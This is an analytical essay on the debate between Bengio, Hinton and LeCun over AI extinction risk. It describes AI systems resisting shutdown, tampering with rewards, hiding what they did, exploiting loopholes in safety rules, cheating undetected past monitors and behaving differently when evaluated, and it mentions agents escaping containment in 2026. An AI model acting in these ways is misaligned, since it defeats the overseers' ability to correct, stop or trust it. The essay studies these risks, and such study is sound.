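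Bengio's 2024 essay starts from what he calls a "very simple and indisputable fact", that nobody knows how to make a human-level AI or a superintelligence behave morally, or even behave as its developers intend. The people who tell him not to worry can't show him a method that demonstrably controls today's most advanced systems, and he thinks many of them feel certain without a chain of reasoning to support it. He has compared AI development to driving up a mountain road in fog in the hope of a prize at the top, a comparison the World Economic Forum put to him on its podcast *Radio Davos*.

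His opponents can reply that delay could also lead to deaths, since AI might cure diseases that are killing people now. Bengio accepts this, but he doesn't think quickly doubling life expectancy is worth much if it means risking that everyone dies or loses their freedom. He would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later. His argument depends heavily on how long the delay lasts, and he doesn't say how long would be too long. If it took thirty years to show that a superintelligence was safe, a great many people would die of diseases that AI might have cured.

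The sceptic in the FAQ worries that a government that took the danger seriously might overreact and monitor every keyboard. Bengio agrees that this would be terrible, and adds that authoritarian governments would probably handle AI badly because nobody can correct their false beliefs. That explains why he opposes such a regime, but it doesn't show that the world could enforce strict limits without one. His most practical suggestion, in the essay, is that the few companies that make the most advanced chips could build them to run only code approved by an authority that the countries involved had chosen together.

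### Is this Pascal's wager?

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of infinite bliss or infinite loss outweighs any finite inconvenience. Critics say warnings about AI use the same trick, since any probability above zero justifies anything once the loss is infinite.

Bengio replies that the probability isn't tiny and that the loss needn't be infinite. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. If extinction is counted only as the deaths of eight billion people, a 5% chance means 400 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance means eight million. A one-in-a-billion chance means eight, which would not justify slowing down a whole industry, so the argument fails if the probability is small enough.

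This seems a good answer to the charge, but the 5% is weak support because the survey polled AI researchers in general, not safety specialists. Bengio says he trusts such a median "to some extent", about as much as economists' long-term predictions, and that it isn't enough to drive policy by itself. Someone who sincerely puts the risk at one in a billion can accept all of Bengio's reasoning and still not worry, though Bengio would ask how anyone could know enough to be that sure.

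### From loss of control to extinction

Hinton left it unclear why an AI that had taken control would kill the people who keep its power stations running. Bengio argues that robots could replace them. An AI as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies working nonstop, and he thinks this might take the field from human-level AI to superintelligence within months. The same AI could do robotics research. A system with the goal of surviving that could use robots for physical work would no longer need people, and it would have "a clear incentive to get rid of humanity", since people might switch it off.

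Bengio considers biological weapons a prime candidate for how an AI would attack. He says armies seldom use them mainly because a pathogen can spread back to their own side and mutate past any cure, but this wouldn't deter an AI, which can't catch a virus. He also uses biological weapons to argue against the idea that many good AIs would defeat a few bad ones, because an attacker can prepare a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders have to start looking for a treatment after people are already ill.

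This fills a gap, but it also makes the danger depend on the robots existing in large numbers and on the AI having self-preservation as a goal.

### The goal and the safety rules

Bengio doesn't think anyone can write down everything an AI must not do. In practice, developers give it a main goal, G, and an approximate safety specification, S, presumably in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve G without violating any reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a plan that satisfies both, much as lawyers look for the most profitable course within the letter of the law. That search is likely to find readings of S that nobody intended.

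Suppose a hospital asks an AI to get the average wait in its emergency department below one hour (G) without turning anyone away or sending home anyone who is still ill (S). If some doctors have little to do in the mornings, the AI can meet both conditions by moving their shifts to the evening. If all the doctors are already busy, no honest plan will get the wait below one hour. But the AI could tell a nurse to greet each patient at the door and record the greeting as the start of treatment. It could also text people in the area that the wait is nine hours, so that fewer of them come. Neither trick turns anyone away, and if the hospital bans both, the AI will look for another.

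The AI in this example understands what the hospital wants, but Bengio points out that understanding a wish is different from acting on it. Greater intelligence, which Hinton thought might correct a misreading, could make this problem worse, because a more intelligent AI would be better at finding loopholes. Legislators usually close a loophole after a company has used it, and Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do the same with a superintelligence.

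The argument is convincing about evasion but less convincing about the scale of the harm. The hospital ends up with false statistics and some sick people who stayed at home, which is bad but recoverable. The argument also assumes that the AI treats S as an obstacle to G. An AI that cared about what the hospital was trying to do wouldn't send the texts.

### How cheating could lead to self-preservation

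One loophole, reward tampering, could be much more dangerous. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error. A program scores what the AI does, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A capable enough AI might take over the computer that stores the score and change it to any number. Bengio argues that the AI would then have to keep people from taking the computer back, which gives it a reason to protect itself.

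Suppose an AI acts to maximize its total reward over 100 steps, and honest work earns it 0.6 per step, or 60 in all. By tampering with its reward, it can get 1 per step until somebody notices and switches it off. If the chance of that is 10% at every step, tampering earns only about 10 on average, so honest work is better. If the AI can first reduce the chance to 0.1%, by hiding what it did or by making itself hard to switch off, tampering earns about 95. The AI therefore has a reason to keep people from stopping it, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal.

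The calculation applies only to an AI that pursues reward for its own sake. Developers use rewards to adjust the network during training, but the finished model may pursue something else. Bengio addresses this in a blog post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, saying that a trained system keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. The agents that escaped their containment in 2026 to cheat on their tasks are evidence for his view, though cheating on a task is far less drastic than taking permanent control of the scoring system.

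### Training that may reward hidden cheating

In the September post, Bengio explains why he doubts that companies can simply train an AI to respect the intention behind its rules. Models first learn from text written by people, who had goals such as staying alive and controlling their own circumstances. A model can pick up those patterns without anyone choosing them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for reasoning its way to answers that someone can check, completing tasks in the outside world, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of.

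Companies call the last of these alignment training. Raters can be wrong, and they often score flattery above an unwelcome truth, so models learn to flatter. Bengio thinks something similar may happen with cheating. According to 董, he warned in the post that the companies' fixes may reward and select the AIs that cheat without getting caught.

If honest work on a hard task earns a reward of 0.6, a cheat that the monitor catches earns 0 and a cheat that it misses earns 1, training will make caught cheats rare and missed cheats common. The company's own figures will therefore show cheating going down. Baum (2026) likewise found, in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, published in December, that training can favour undetected violations whenever breaking a rule earns more on average, after penalties, than keeping it.

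A better monitor would help, and if it caught nearly everything, honesty would again be the model's better strategy. But Bengio worries about the trend, because a larger model that trains for longer is also better at finding what the monitor misses. He thinks this behaviour could become more severe unless developers change the principles they use to train their most advanced models. He also writes that the outcome "is not inevitable", and he has an alternative in mind.

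### Scientist AI

In the FAQ he was already "quite confident" that people could build superhuman oracles, systems that answer questions but have no goals, no autonomy and no wish to preserve themselves. In February 2025 he and his colleagues published a paper on a design of this kind, which they call Scientist AI. One part of it comes up with theories that might explain the data. Another part answers questions by consulting many theories at once and giving more weight to those that the data support better:

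P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, given the theory).

The result is a probability. In June 2025, when Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the system, he said its models would have a "sense of humility" about whether an answer was right (Fortune, 2025).

Scientist AI could then check the actions of ordinary agents, as Bengio (2025) proposed that April in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. Suppose the hospital's agent tries to delete a folder. Scientist AI assigns a 95% probability to the theory that the folder holds temporary copies and 5% to the theory that it holds the only set of patient records. Deleting it would be harmless in the first case and disastrous in the second, so the chance of serious harm is 5%. If the hospital has set a limit of 0.1%, the guardrail blocks the command, whereas a system that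 acted on its best guess would have deleted the folder.

A predictor like this has no G, so it gains nothing by bending S, and it has no stream of future rewards to protect. LawZero's 2026 technical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also addresses a problem with current models, which can sometimes detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. This makes tests less reliable, which is a good reason to want a system that is safe because of how it works.

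Some of the loophole problem remains. Someone still has to define harm for the predictor, and the agent it supervises still has a goal and will benefit from any action the predictor wrongly lets through. But the system interpreting the rules no longer benefits from misreading them.

Bengio himself pointed out a different weakness in 2023. Anyone can turn an oracle into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and then carries that action out. Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT. A method for building safe AI is therefore not enough, because someone may ignore it, which is why he keeps calling for regulation and treaties as well as research.

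### Would anyone use it?

*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of Bengio's April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, describes what was until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI. Companies want AI that does things, and a system that only answers questions seems bound to lose to agents that can write software or run a business.

The guardrail is one answer, since a company can keep its agents and add a checker. In the interview he went further and said new research lets him turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its "safety guarantees". He thinks the design need not cost more and that developers could build it step by step. 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit that produces the podcast, adds in its introduction to the transcript that such agents might even be more capable, thanks to better or at least clearer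 reasoning.

If he is right, the objection largely disappears, because companies would switch out of self-interest. But the original case for safety was that the system had no goals, and an agent built on top of it needs some. The safety guarantees now have to come from how the predictor controls the agent, which is harder to show. Critics doubt that the approach would be so reliable in practice, and they worry that it will arrive too late, because the leading systems are advancing fast and are expensive to match. *Yoshua Bengio warns hyperintelligent AI with “preservation goals” could threaten human extinction* (2026) reports that LawZero started with only $30 million, and repeats his warning that such machines could become an existential threat within a decade.

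Bengio doesn't expect companies to choose safety on their own either. In the 2024 essay he cites fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, to show that profit and the public interest can diverge. He adds that developers easily convince themselves they will solve the safety problem in time, a kind of wishful thinking related to his essay on researchers' psychology.

### Has he become more hopeful?

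Bengio has become more optimistic about the technical problem of making AI safe. In 2024 he wrote that nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, but he now thinks he may know how to build a safe one. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a solution to AI's biggest safety risks and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year.

He is much less hopeful about what companies and governments will do. A few weeks later he launched the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large expert panel he chairs. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that efforts to reduce the risks weren't keeping up, and quoted him as saying that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In the April interview he called it absurd for companies to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors.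 On 24 November he was still warning that "We're racing towards huge dangers", which CBS News used as the headline of its interview with him.

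## Why does LeCun reject the extinction warnings?

LeCun agrees with Hinton and Bengio that machines will one day be more intelligent than people in every domain, but he doesn't expect this to end badly. He thinks this will require a different kind of machine from today's large language models, one that pursues objectives engineers have built into it. He believes such a machine won't seek power unless somebody designs it to, that engineers will have time to find and fix its faults, and that if criminals get hold of one, the police will have a better one. Even if he is right about large language models, their limits would only delay the danger, so his case depends mostly on his claims about the machines that will replace them.

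### Errors that add up

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at MIT, argued that this dooms long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making an answer wrong, a 500-token answer, which fills most of a page, has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66%, chance of being correct. LeCun called the problem "not fixable" without a major redesign.

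The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every token is equally risky, however well the answer has gone so far, and that a wrong turn is final. Neither assumption fits current models. Errors cluster at a few hard decisions, while most tokens just finish a phrase the model has already begun. If a 500-token answer contains ten real decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, about 90% of answers come out right. Models also now reason in writing before they answer, which lets them catch mistakes and backtrack. If a model catches 99 out of 100 of its mistakes, the effective e falls to 0.0001, and about 95% of its 500-token answers will be correct.

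The argument is still partly right, since a model can miss its own mistake for the same reason it made it, and long tasks still go wrong more often than short ones. But the formula shows only that LLMs need a way to catch errors, not that they can't be reliable.

LeCun also objects in the slides that an LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. This limit matters less for a model that can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, because each token adds computation.

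### The exception for mathematics and software

According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that present AI only reproduces the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He had explained this exception earlier that year in a UN Open Source Week speech, which Belshaw (2026) transcribes in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He said that in those two fields the reasoning is closely tied to the language itself, and a computer can check whether a new program or theorem is correct. AI systems can therefore improve themselves in these fields but, in his view, hardly anywhere else.

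This is a large concession, because LeCun's 2023 slides listed mathematics among the things that LLMs were not good at. Errors should also compound in a long proof, since one bad line can ruin it. The automatic check compensates by identifying any correct proof among many attempts. If a model finds a correct proof only one time in ten, fifty independent attempts have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one.

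The exception also covers much of AI research, which consists largely of software and mathematics. Bengio argues that human-level AI could lead to superintelligence by doing this research, and a system that can't load a dishwasher could still help design a system that can. LeCun could reply that new ideas in AI need experiments, which take time and expensive computers and would slow the process down. But researchers often score those experiments automatically too, so AI research looks more like his exception than like housework.

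### Human-level AI by another route

LeCun's better evidence against LLMs comes from the physical world. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, Nam (2026) reports him saying in Seoul that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that there are no fully autonomous cars, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. Language "turns out to be easy", he said, unlike the real world. In Paris that July, he had argued that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

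The lack of good robots does little to rule out a loss of control, since an AI doesn't need a body to hack a power grid or persuade people to do things. It is more relevant to extinction, because an AI can't replace the people it depends on with current robots, which struggle to clear a table. This seems to be the strongest point against the extinction warnings in LeCun's criticism of LLMs, but it holds only until someone builds better robots. LeCun is trying to help do that through AMI Labs, which is building the world models he thinks robots lack.

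LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive eventually. In 2023 he said it was "years to decades" away and that machines as clever as cats and dogs would come first. At the UN in 2026 he said it would take "much longer" than two or three years. VentureBeat reported that during the quarrel on X in autumn 2023, he complained that technology leaders imagined superhuman AI with "all the characteristics of current LLMs". If he is right that it will be different, much of today's research on controlling how LLMs behave will be of little use for it, and nobody will have practised on the new systems.

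### Would a machine want power?

LeCun told the Paris press event in June 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world is "a projection of human nature on machines", Taylor reports. Many people desire power because they evolved from social animals among which high rank brought food and mates, but machines have no such ancestry. LeCun adds in the MIT slides that intelligence isn't linked to a desire to dominate "even in humans". Many physicists, for example, are highly intelligent but don't seek power over others.

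LeCun is probably right that the human drive to dominate comes from evolution. Hinton partly agrees, having written that digital intelligences should be less prone to war because they did not evolve. But the warnings don't depend on AI having such a drive. In Hinton's carbon dioxide example, the AI tries to stay switched on because it can't finish its task otherwise, not because it is trying to rule anybody. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point when he says "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

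The comparison with physicists doesn't help much either. A clever person who wanted to control the world would face eight billion others, many of them about as clever, and would usually prefer to do other things. Neither fact shows what a system would do if it were far more capable than all those people and had a task that control would make easier.

In Paris LeCun also pointed out that an AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. This is reassuring if the system has no reason to keep people away from the switch, but that is the point in dispute. He therefore needs a way to build a machine whose objectives rule out such a reason, and he has proposed one.

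### How his machine would decide what to do

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described a machine with six parts:

- A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- A world model predicts how that state will change if the machine takes a given action.
- A cost module gives any state, real or imagined, a single number that stands for "discomfort".
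- An actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest cost.
- A short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- A configurator adjusts the other parts to the task at hand.

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions. The world model takes the present state s[0] and the first action a[0] and predicts the next state, then uses that prediction to work out the one after it, so that s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores:

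F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).

The actor adjusts the actions to lower F until it finds a plan for which F is low enough. The machine then carries out only the first step or the first few, observes the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers have long controlled machinery in a similar way, called model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the machine learns its own world model, largely by observation, and also learns part of the cost function.

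Designers hard-wire one part of the system's cost, the intrinsic cost, which LeCun says must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the design, compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture and other people. LeCun's guardrails belong to the hard-wired part. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" as one example of an intrinsic cost.

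Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a pot of hot soup to the table while a toddler sits on the floor. Each second adds 1 penalty point, and a guardrail adds 100 if hot liquid comes within a metre of a person. The direct route takes ten seconds but passes the child, so its penalty is 110. The route round the table takes sixteen seconds, so its penalty is 16. The robot chooses the route with the lower penalty, and it doesn't need to learn this from an accident.

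An LLM agent has no separate step of this kind. Its next action comes from habits it acquired in training, which a clever prompt can sometimes bypass. According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese report on the Seoul event, LeCun conceded that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain an LLM completely. According to 박's report of the same event, he said that fine-tuning can stop LLMs from giving dangerous answers. Both could be true if fine-tuning works on ordinary users but fails against determined ones. Either way, his design would be an improvement in one respect, because engineers could read the guardrail, test it, and check what the machine predicted before it acted.

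### Can anyone write the guardrails?

Writing a guardrail as a penalty doesn't solve Bengio's problem with imperfect safety rules. LeCun's task objective and guardrail are Bengio's G and S in a different notation. The robot has a third option, which is to carry the child into the hall, shut the door and come back for the soup. If that takes 14 seconds, the penalty is 14 points, less than for going around the table, and no hot liquid goes near anyone. The engineers can add a penalty for shutting children in halls, but the robot will then choose the next low-penalty plan that nobody thought of. A better world model won't help here, because the robot correctly predicted where the child would end up.

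Combining the task and the guardrail in one sum also makes the penalty hard to set. If the penalty were 5 points instead of 100, the direct route would total 15 points, and the robot would carry the soup past the child instead of going around. A very large penalty prevents that, but if every route carries some small risk of a spill near a person, the robot may never leave the stove.

Hard-wiring also protects less than it seems to:

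- The configurator sets the weight of each cost term for the task at hand. A guardrail that nobody can rewrite is still useless if its weight drops to zero, so designers would have to lock the weights too.
- For familiar tasks, the machine can skip planning and act on a trained reflex, which consults neither the world model nor the cost. The guardrail then works only as well as the reflex imitates it.
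- The cost module reads the state of the world from the perception module. If perception keeps learning, a fixed rule may end up measuring something different from what its designers meant.

Engineers could probably fix each of these problems. The deeper objection is that nobody knows which intrinsic costs to write. Byrnes argues this in detail in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as possible intrinsic costs, and for a robot, hunger would mean a low battery. Byrnes points out that a machine built to avoid a low battery has a reason to make sure people can never refuse to recharge it. LeCun's proposal also fits badly with his claim that machines will lack the drives evolution gave people, since it would install rough equivalents of some of them.

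The paper also suggests social drives, such as finding human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes imagines engineers training a network to score what the robot sees for human joy and pain, then freezing the network and making it part of the robot's cost function. The robot could get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and keeping them on morphine and heroin, so that they deliriously thank it all day. He doesn't claim that it would do exactly this, but he guesses that some failure of this kind would be pretty likely.

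A planner makes such failures more likely because it searches for low scores. Suppose one plan in every 100,000 is terrible but gets a very low score from the cost module. A planner that considers a million plans will find about ten of these, and they will rank among its best options. LeCun recognises part of this problem in the MIT slides, where he lists "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space" among the things still to solve.

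Byrnes had to guess at what LeCun had in mind, since the paper mentions kindness in only a few phrases. He thinks the problem may well have a solution, because most human brains contain some mechanism that makes people care about others. His criticism therefore shows that LeCun hasn't yet supplied the part that would make the design safe, not that the design is unsafe. In Seoul, LeCun admitted that making it safe isn't a simple technical task but insisted that engineers can do it, 金融界 reports.

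He also argues in the slides that people have plenty of experience designing objectives for "human and superhuman entities", and that "it's called law making". By superhuman entities he presumably means companies and states. The comparison is fair, but Bengio uses it to argue the opposite, because legislators usually learn about a loophole after someone has exploited it.

### Jet engines and second chances

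LeCun would say that engineers learn how to make a technology safe after they start building it. In Paris, he said that "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" would have been a silly question in 1930 because nobody had built one yet, and that turbojets eventually became extremely reliable. He thinks people are anxious about human-level AI because it is hard to picture safety features for a machine that doesn't exist. In Seoul, he went further and said that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. He argued that AI progresses gradually in many separate fields, so a machine with superpowers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity.

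If AI progresses gradually, reaching the intelligence of a cat before that of a person, its early failures will be small and engineers can study them. LeCun expects "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems" to solve the problem of giving AI the right objectives.

Jet travel became safe partly through disasters. Two de Havilland Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in mid-air in early 1954, killing everyone on board. Investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed the way they built aircraft. They could do this because the crashes left the rest of the world intact. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares LeCun's reasoning on a podcast with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Yampolskiy argues against relying on trial and error, since an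 existential disaster allows no second chance.

LeCun can reply that small failures will come first, but this helps only if they resemble the catastrophic one. A turbojet can't detect that it is being tested, whereas current AI models can sometimes detect an evaluation and behave differently. A fix that worked on a weaker system may also fail on a stronger one that is better at finding loopholes.

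His method also depends on good sandboxes. He told Forlini that the rogue agent incidents of 2026 were "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, many of the laboratories now developing AI by trial and error are not very good at containing failures.

The comparison with jets supports more regulation than LeCun seems to want. Aviation authorities require manufacturers to show that an engine is safe before it carries passengers, which is close to what Bengio asks of AI developers. LeCun opposes regulation of research and development, and he replied in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". This relies on every builder noticing the danger in time and stopping.

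### Good AIs, bad AIs and open models

The MIT slides say of criminals: "Their evil AI will be inferior to the Good Guys' AI police." Koçak and colleagues set out the reasoning. An AI that tries to manipulate someone will first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. Breakthroughs also spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead for long. In Seoul LeCun added that AI may eventually favour defenders in cybersecurity, because they usually have more resources and can share what they learn more openly.

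This is plausible for persuasion and hacking, though it assumes that the assistant acts in its owner's interest. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, where Bengio expects the attacker to have a head start. A good AI might design a vaccine in a day, but somebody would still have to manufacture billions of doses.

LeCun wants companies to publish their models for anyone to download and modify, partly because of his belief in defence but mainly for political reasons. He told the UN audience that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and that no assistant is unbiased. He thinks it would endanger democracy and cultural diversity if a handful of American and Chinese companies owned them all. He called restricting access to AI on security grounds "medieval obscurantism" and compared it to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

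LeCun is also chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared open model. Each country or company keeps its own data, trains a copy of the model on it and exchanges only the network's weights with the others. Essentially the same method persuaded Hinton that digital networks will outdo people. LeCun values it because it lets a country contribute its culture without handing over its archives.

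Hinton thinks open release is reckless. When he and LeCun argued about it on X in 2023, Hinton compared it to open-sourcing nuclear weapons, according to Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*. Balakrishnan and McIntyre's *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* reports that he has also likened releasing big models to letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain.

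Comparing current AI models to atom bombs is unfair. Millions of people use the models for harmless work, and a defender can use one to find and fix a security hole, while a second atom bomb doesn't protect anybody from the first. The comparison fits what happens after release better, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and anyone who prefers the old version can ignore the developer's later corrections.

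Open release conflicts with another part of LeCun's position. He relies on engineers to fix faults as they appear, but open release makes some faults permanent, even if it also lets more people find them. The machine can't change his guardrails, but a person who has downloaded the whole system can delete them. He would then have to depend entirely on the good guys' AI police. He could keep the guardrails and restrict the most dangerous models, but he considers that kind of control a greater threat than the misuse it prevents.

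### Less likely than an asteroid

LeCun usually gives his probability as a comparison. In CBS News' *Some experts push for transparency, open sourcing in AI development*, an interview from his time at Meta, he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity "below the chances of an asteroid hitting the earth" and of global nuclear war. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits roughly once in a hundred million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. Almost anyone would rate a global nuclear war thousands of times more likely, so the asteroid comparison sets the upper limit on his estimate. He had used the same comparison at the Munk Debate. By October 2026 he was telling Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all".

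If the risk of extinction is one in a million, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 8,000. Bengio's argument for slowing down would be weak at that level, so LeCun's conclusion follows from his estimate. But the estimate is hard to support. Scientists estimate asteroid risk by counting craters and tracking objects in space, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. LeCun told CBS News that the disagreement comes down to faith in people, and that he trusts the world's institutions to keep AI safe.

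His arguments would have to be extremely reliable to support such a low number. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if he is wrong on all four of these points: machines won't seek control, guardrails will hold, engineers will have time to fix what breaks, and good AIs will stop bad ones. If the four are independent, each can have only about a 3% chance of being wrong for the chance of a catastrophe to be as low as one in a million. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is one in 10,000.

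LeCun's points are probably not independent. A machine that finds a loophole in its guardrails may also acquire a reason to seek control, and one that arrives sooner than he expects would leave less time to prepare the defence. If the first point has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each of the other three then has an even chance of being wrong too, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25%. Someone could agree with LeCun on every point, fairly confidently, and still estimate a risk more than ten thousand times higher than the asteroid's.

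## Which premises divide them?

LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio mainly about whether a very capable AI would come into conflict with people, and whether people could still stop it if it did. All three expect machines to become more intelligent than people, and none thinks extinction would be acceptable. LeCun and Bengio had already set out much of this disagreement by 2019, in the comments under a Facebook post.

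### The coffee robot

At the end of September 2019, LeCun posted the *Scientific American* article in which he and Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. According to Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, a debate started spontaneously in the comments. The Next Web (2019) had reported on it by 10 October. A reader later published a transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

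A commenter called Elliot Olds objected that LeCun had never addressed the real worry. Olds argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down and would seek power, because both would help it make money.

Stuart Russell turned this into a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p, a robot that ignores the human earns 1 − p on average, while one that presses the button first earns 1. Pressing is therefore better for any p above zero, and the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do it. Russell said the point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation".

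Bengio asked LeCun what he made of this, and LeCun gave five replies:

- Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
- Nobody would be stupid enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaves.
- Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
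- A second machine, built only to neutralize the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

Safeguards do solve the toy problem. If the robot loses 2 points for pressing the button, pressing earns it −1 overall, while leaving the human alone earns at least 0. But suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door, and nobody thought to penalize that. Locking the door earns 1, and people again can't switch the robot off until it has the coffee. Richard Mallah, another commenter, argued more generally that there are too many such caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before getting it right.

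LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave them out. Russell thought people were already building machines with the wrong objectives "all the time". LeCun pointed out that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion, which showed that people can correct an objective when problems appear. Russell replied that this supported his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, but they disagreed about whether people could still correct a system clever enough to resist.

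Zador argued instead that killing people is a bad plan for a robot, since people would retaliate. A robot powerful enough not to fear retaliation would have endless other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. This is a decent argument against extinction, but it describes a loss of control. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

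### Where the debate got stuck

Before the thread ended, Bengio summed it up by saying he thought the disagreement came down to whether people can deal with machines whose values don't quite match their own. He wasn't sure they could, but he thought it reasonable to expect that they would learn to. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk.

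LeCun didn't accept that the remaining risk was of this kind. He wrote that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such", and that those debating the risk were "arguing about the sex of angels" because they didn't have even the beginning of a design for such machines.

Bengio also said that an AI might become intelligent enough to foil people's attempts to set its objectives. LeCun replied that people could then build an equally powerful AI to set them, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces fake images or other data, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio answered that learned judges of this sort tend to be biased. If engineers freeze the discriminator and keep training the generator against it, the generator ends up producing the same thing over and over because the discriminator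 accepts it. This is a technical version of his later worry about AIs that learn to cheat without getting caught.

Bengio therefore had most of his argument four years before he signed anything about extinction. But in 2019 he thought such machines were "not for tomorrow", and by 2023 he expected them much sooner. His forecast seems to have changed more than his reasoning.

Few people seem to have changed their minds during the debate, as the blogger TurnTrout later judged in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. TurnTrout often agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought everyone was confused about the question. Russell had shown that seeking power can be the best plan for a machine, and Zador had replied that it usually isn't. TurnTrout thought they should have debated how probable it is, given their beliefs about the objectives machines will have. That criticism seems right, and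 it applies to much of what the laureates have said since.

### Nine thousand pairs of arguments

Koçak and colleagues tried to measure where such arguments diverge. They used nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show that has featured many AI researchers. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. A third, GPT-4.1, checked both versions against the source and made the final decision.

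The models sorted the premises into five types: factual premises about what is or was true, forecasts of what will happen, causal premises about what leads to what, value premises about what is good or bad, and definitions of what a term covers.

The podcast yielded 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Matching each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, and leaving out the 40 pairs in which one person drew both, gives 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these as conclusions that the same speaker could not hold together. The figure was only 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for those about human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk therefore do contradict each other, which can't be taken for granted in a public debate.

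For each conflicting pair, the models looked for the premises that clashed. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a root disagreement. Koçak and colleagues compared the results with a baseline in which clashes fell on premises at random, so that a type that made up a tenth of the premises would account for about a tenth of the clashes.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Baseline |
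|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

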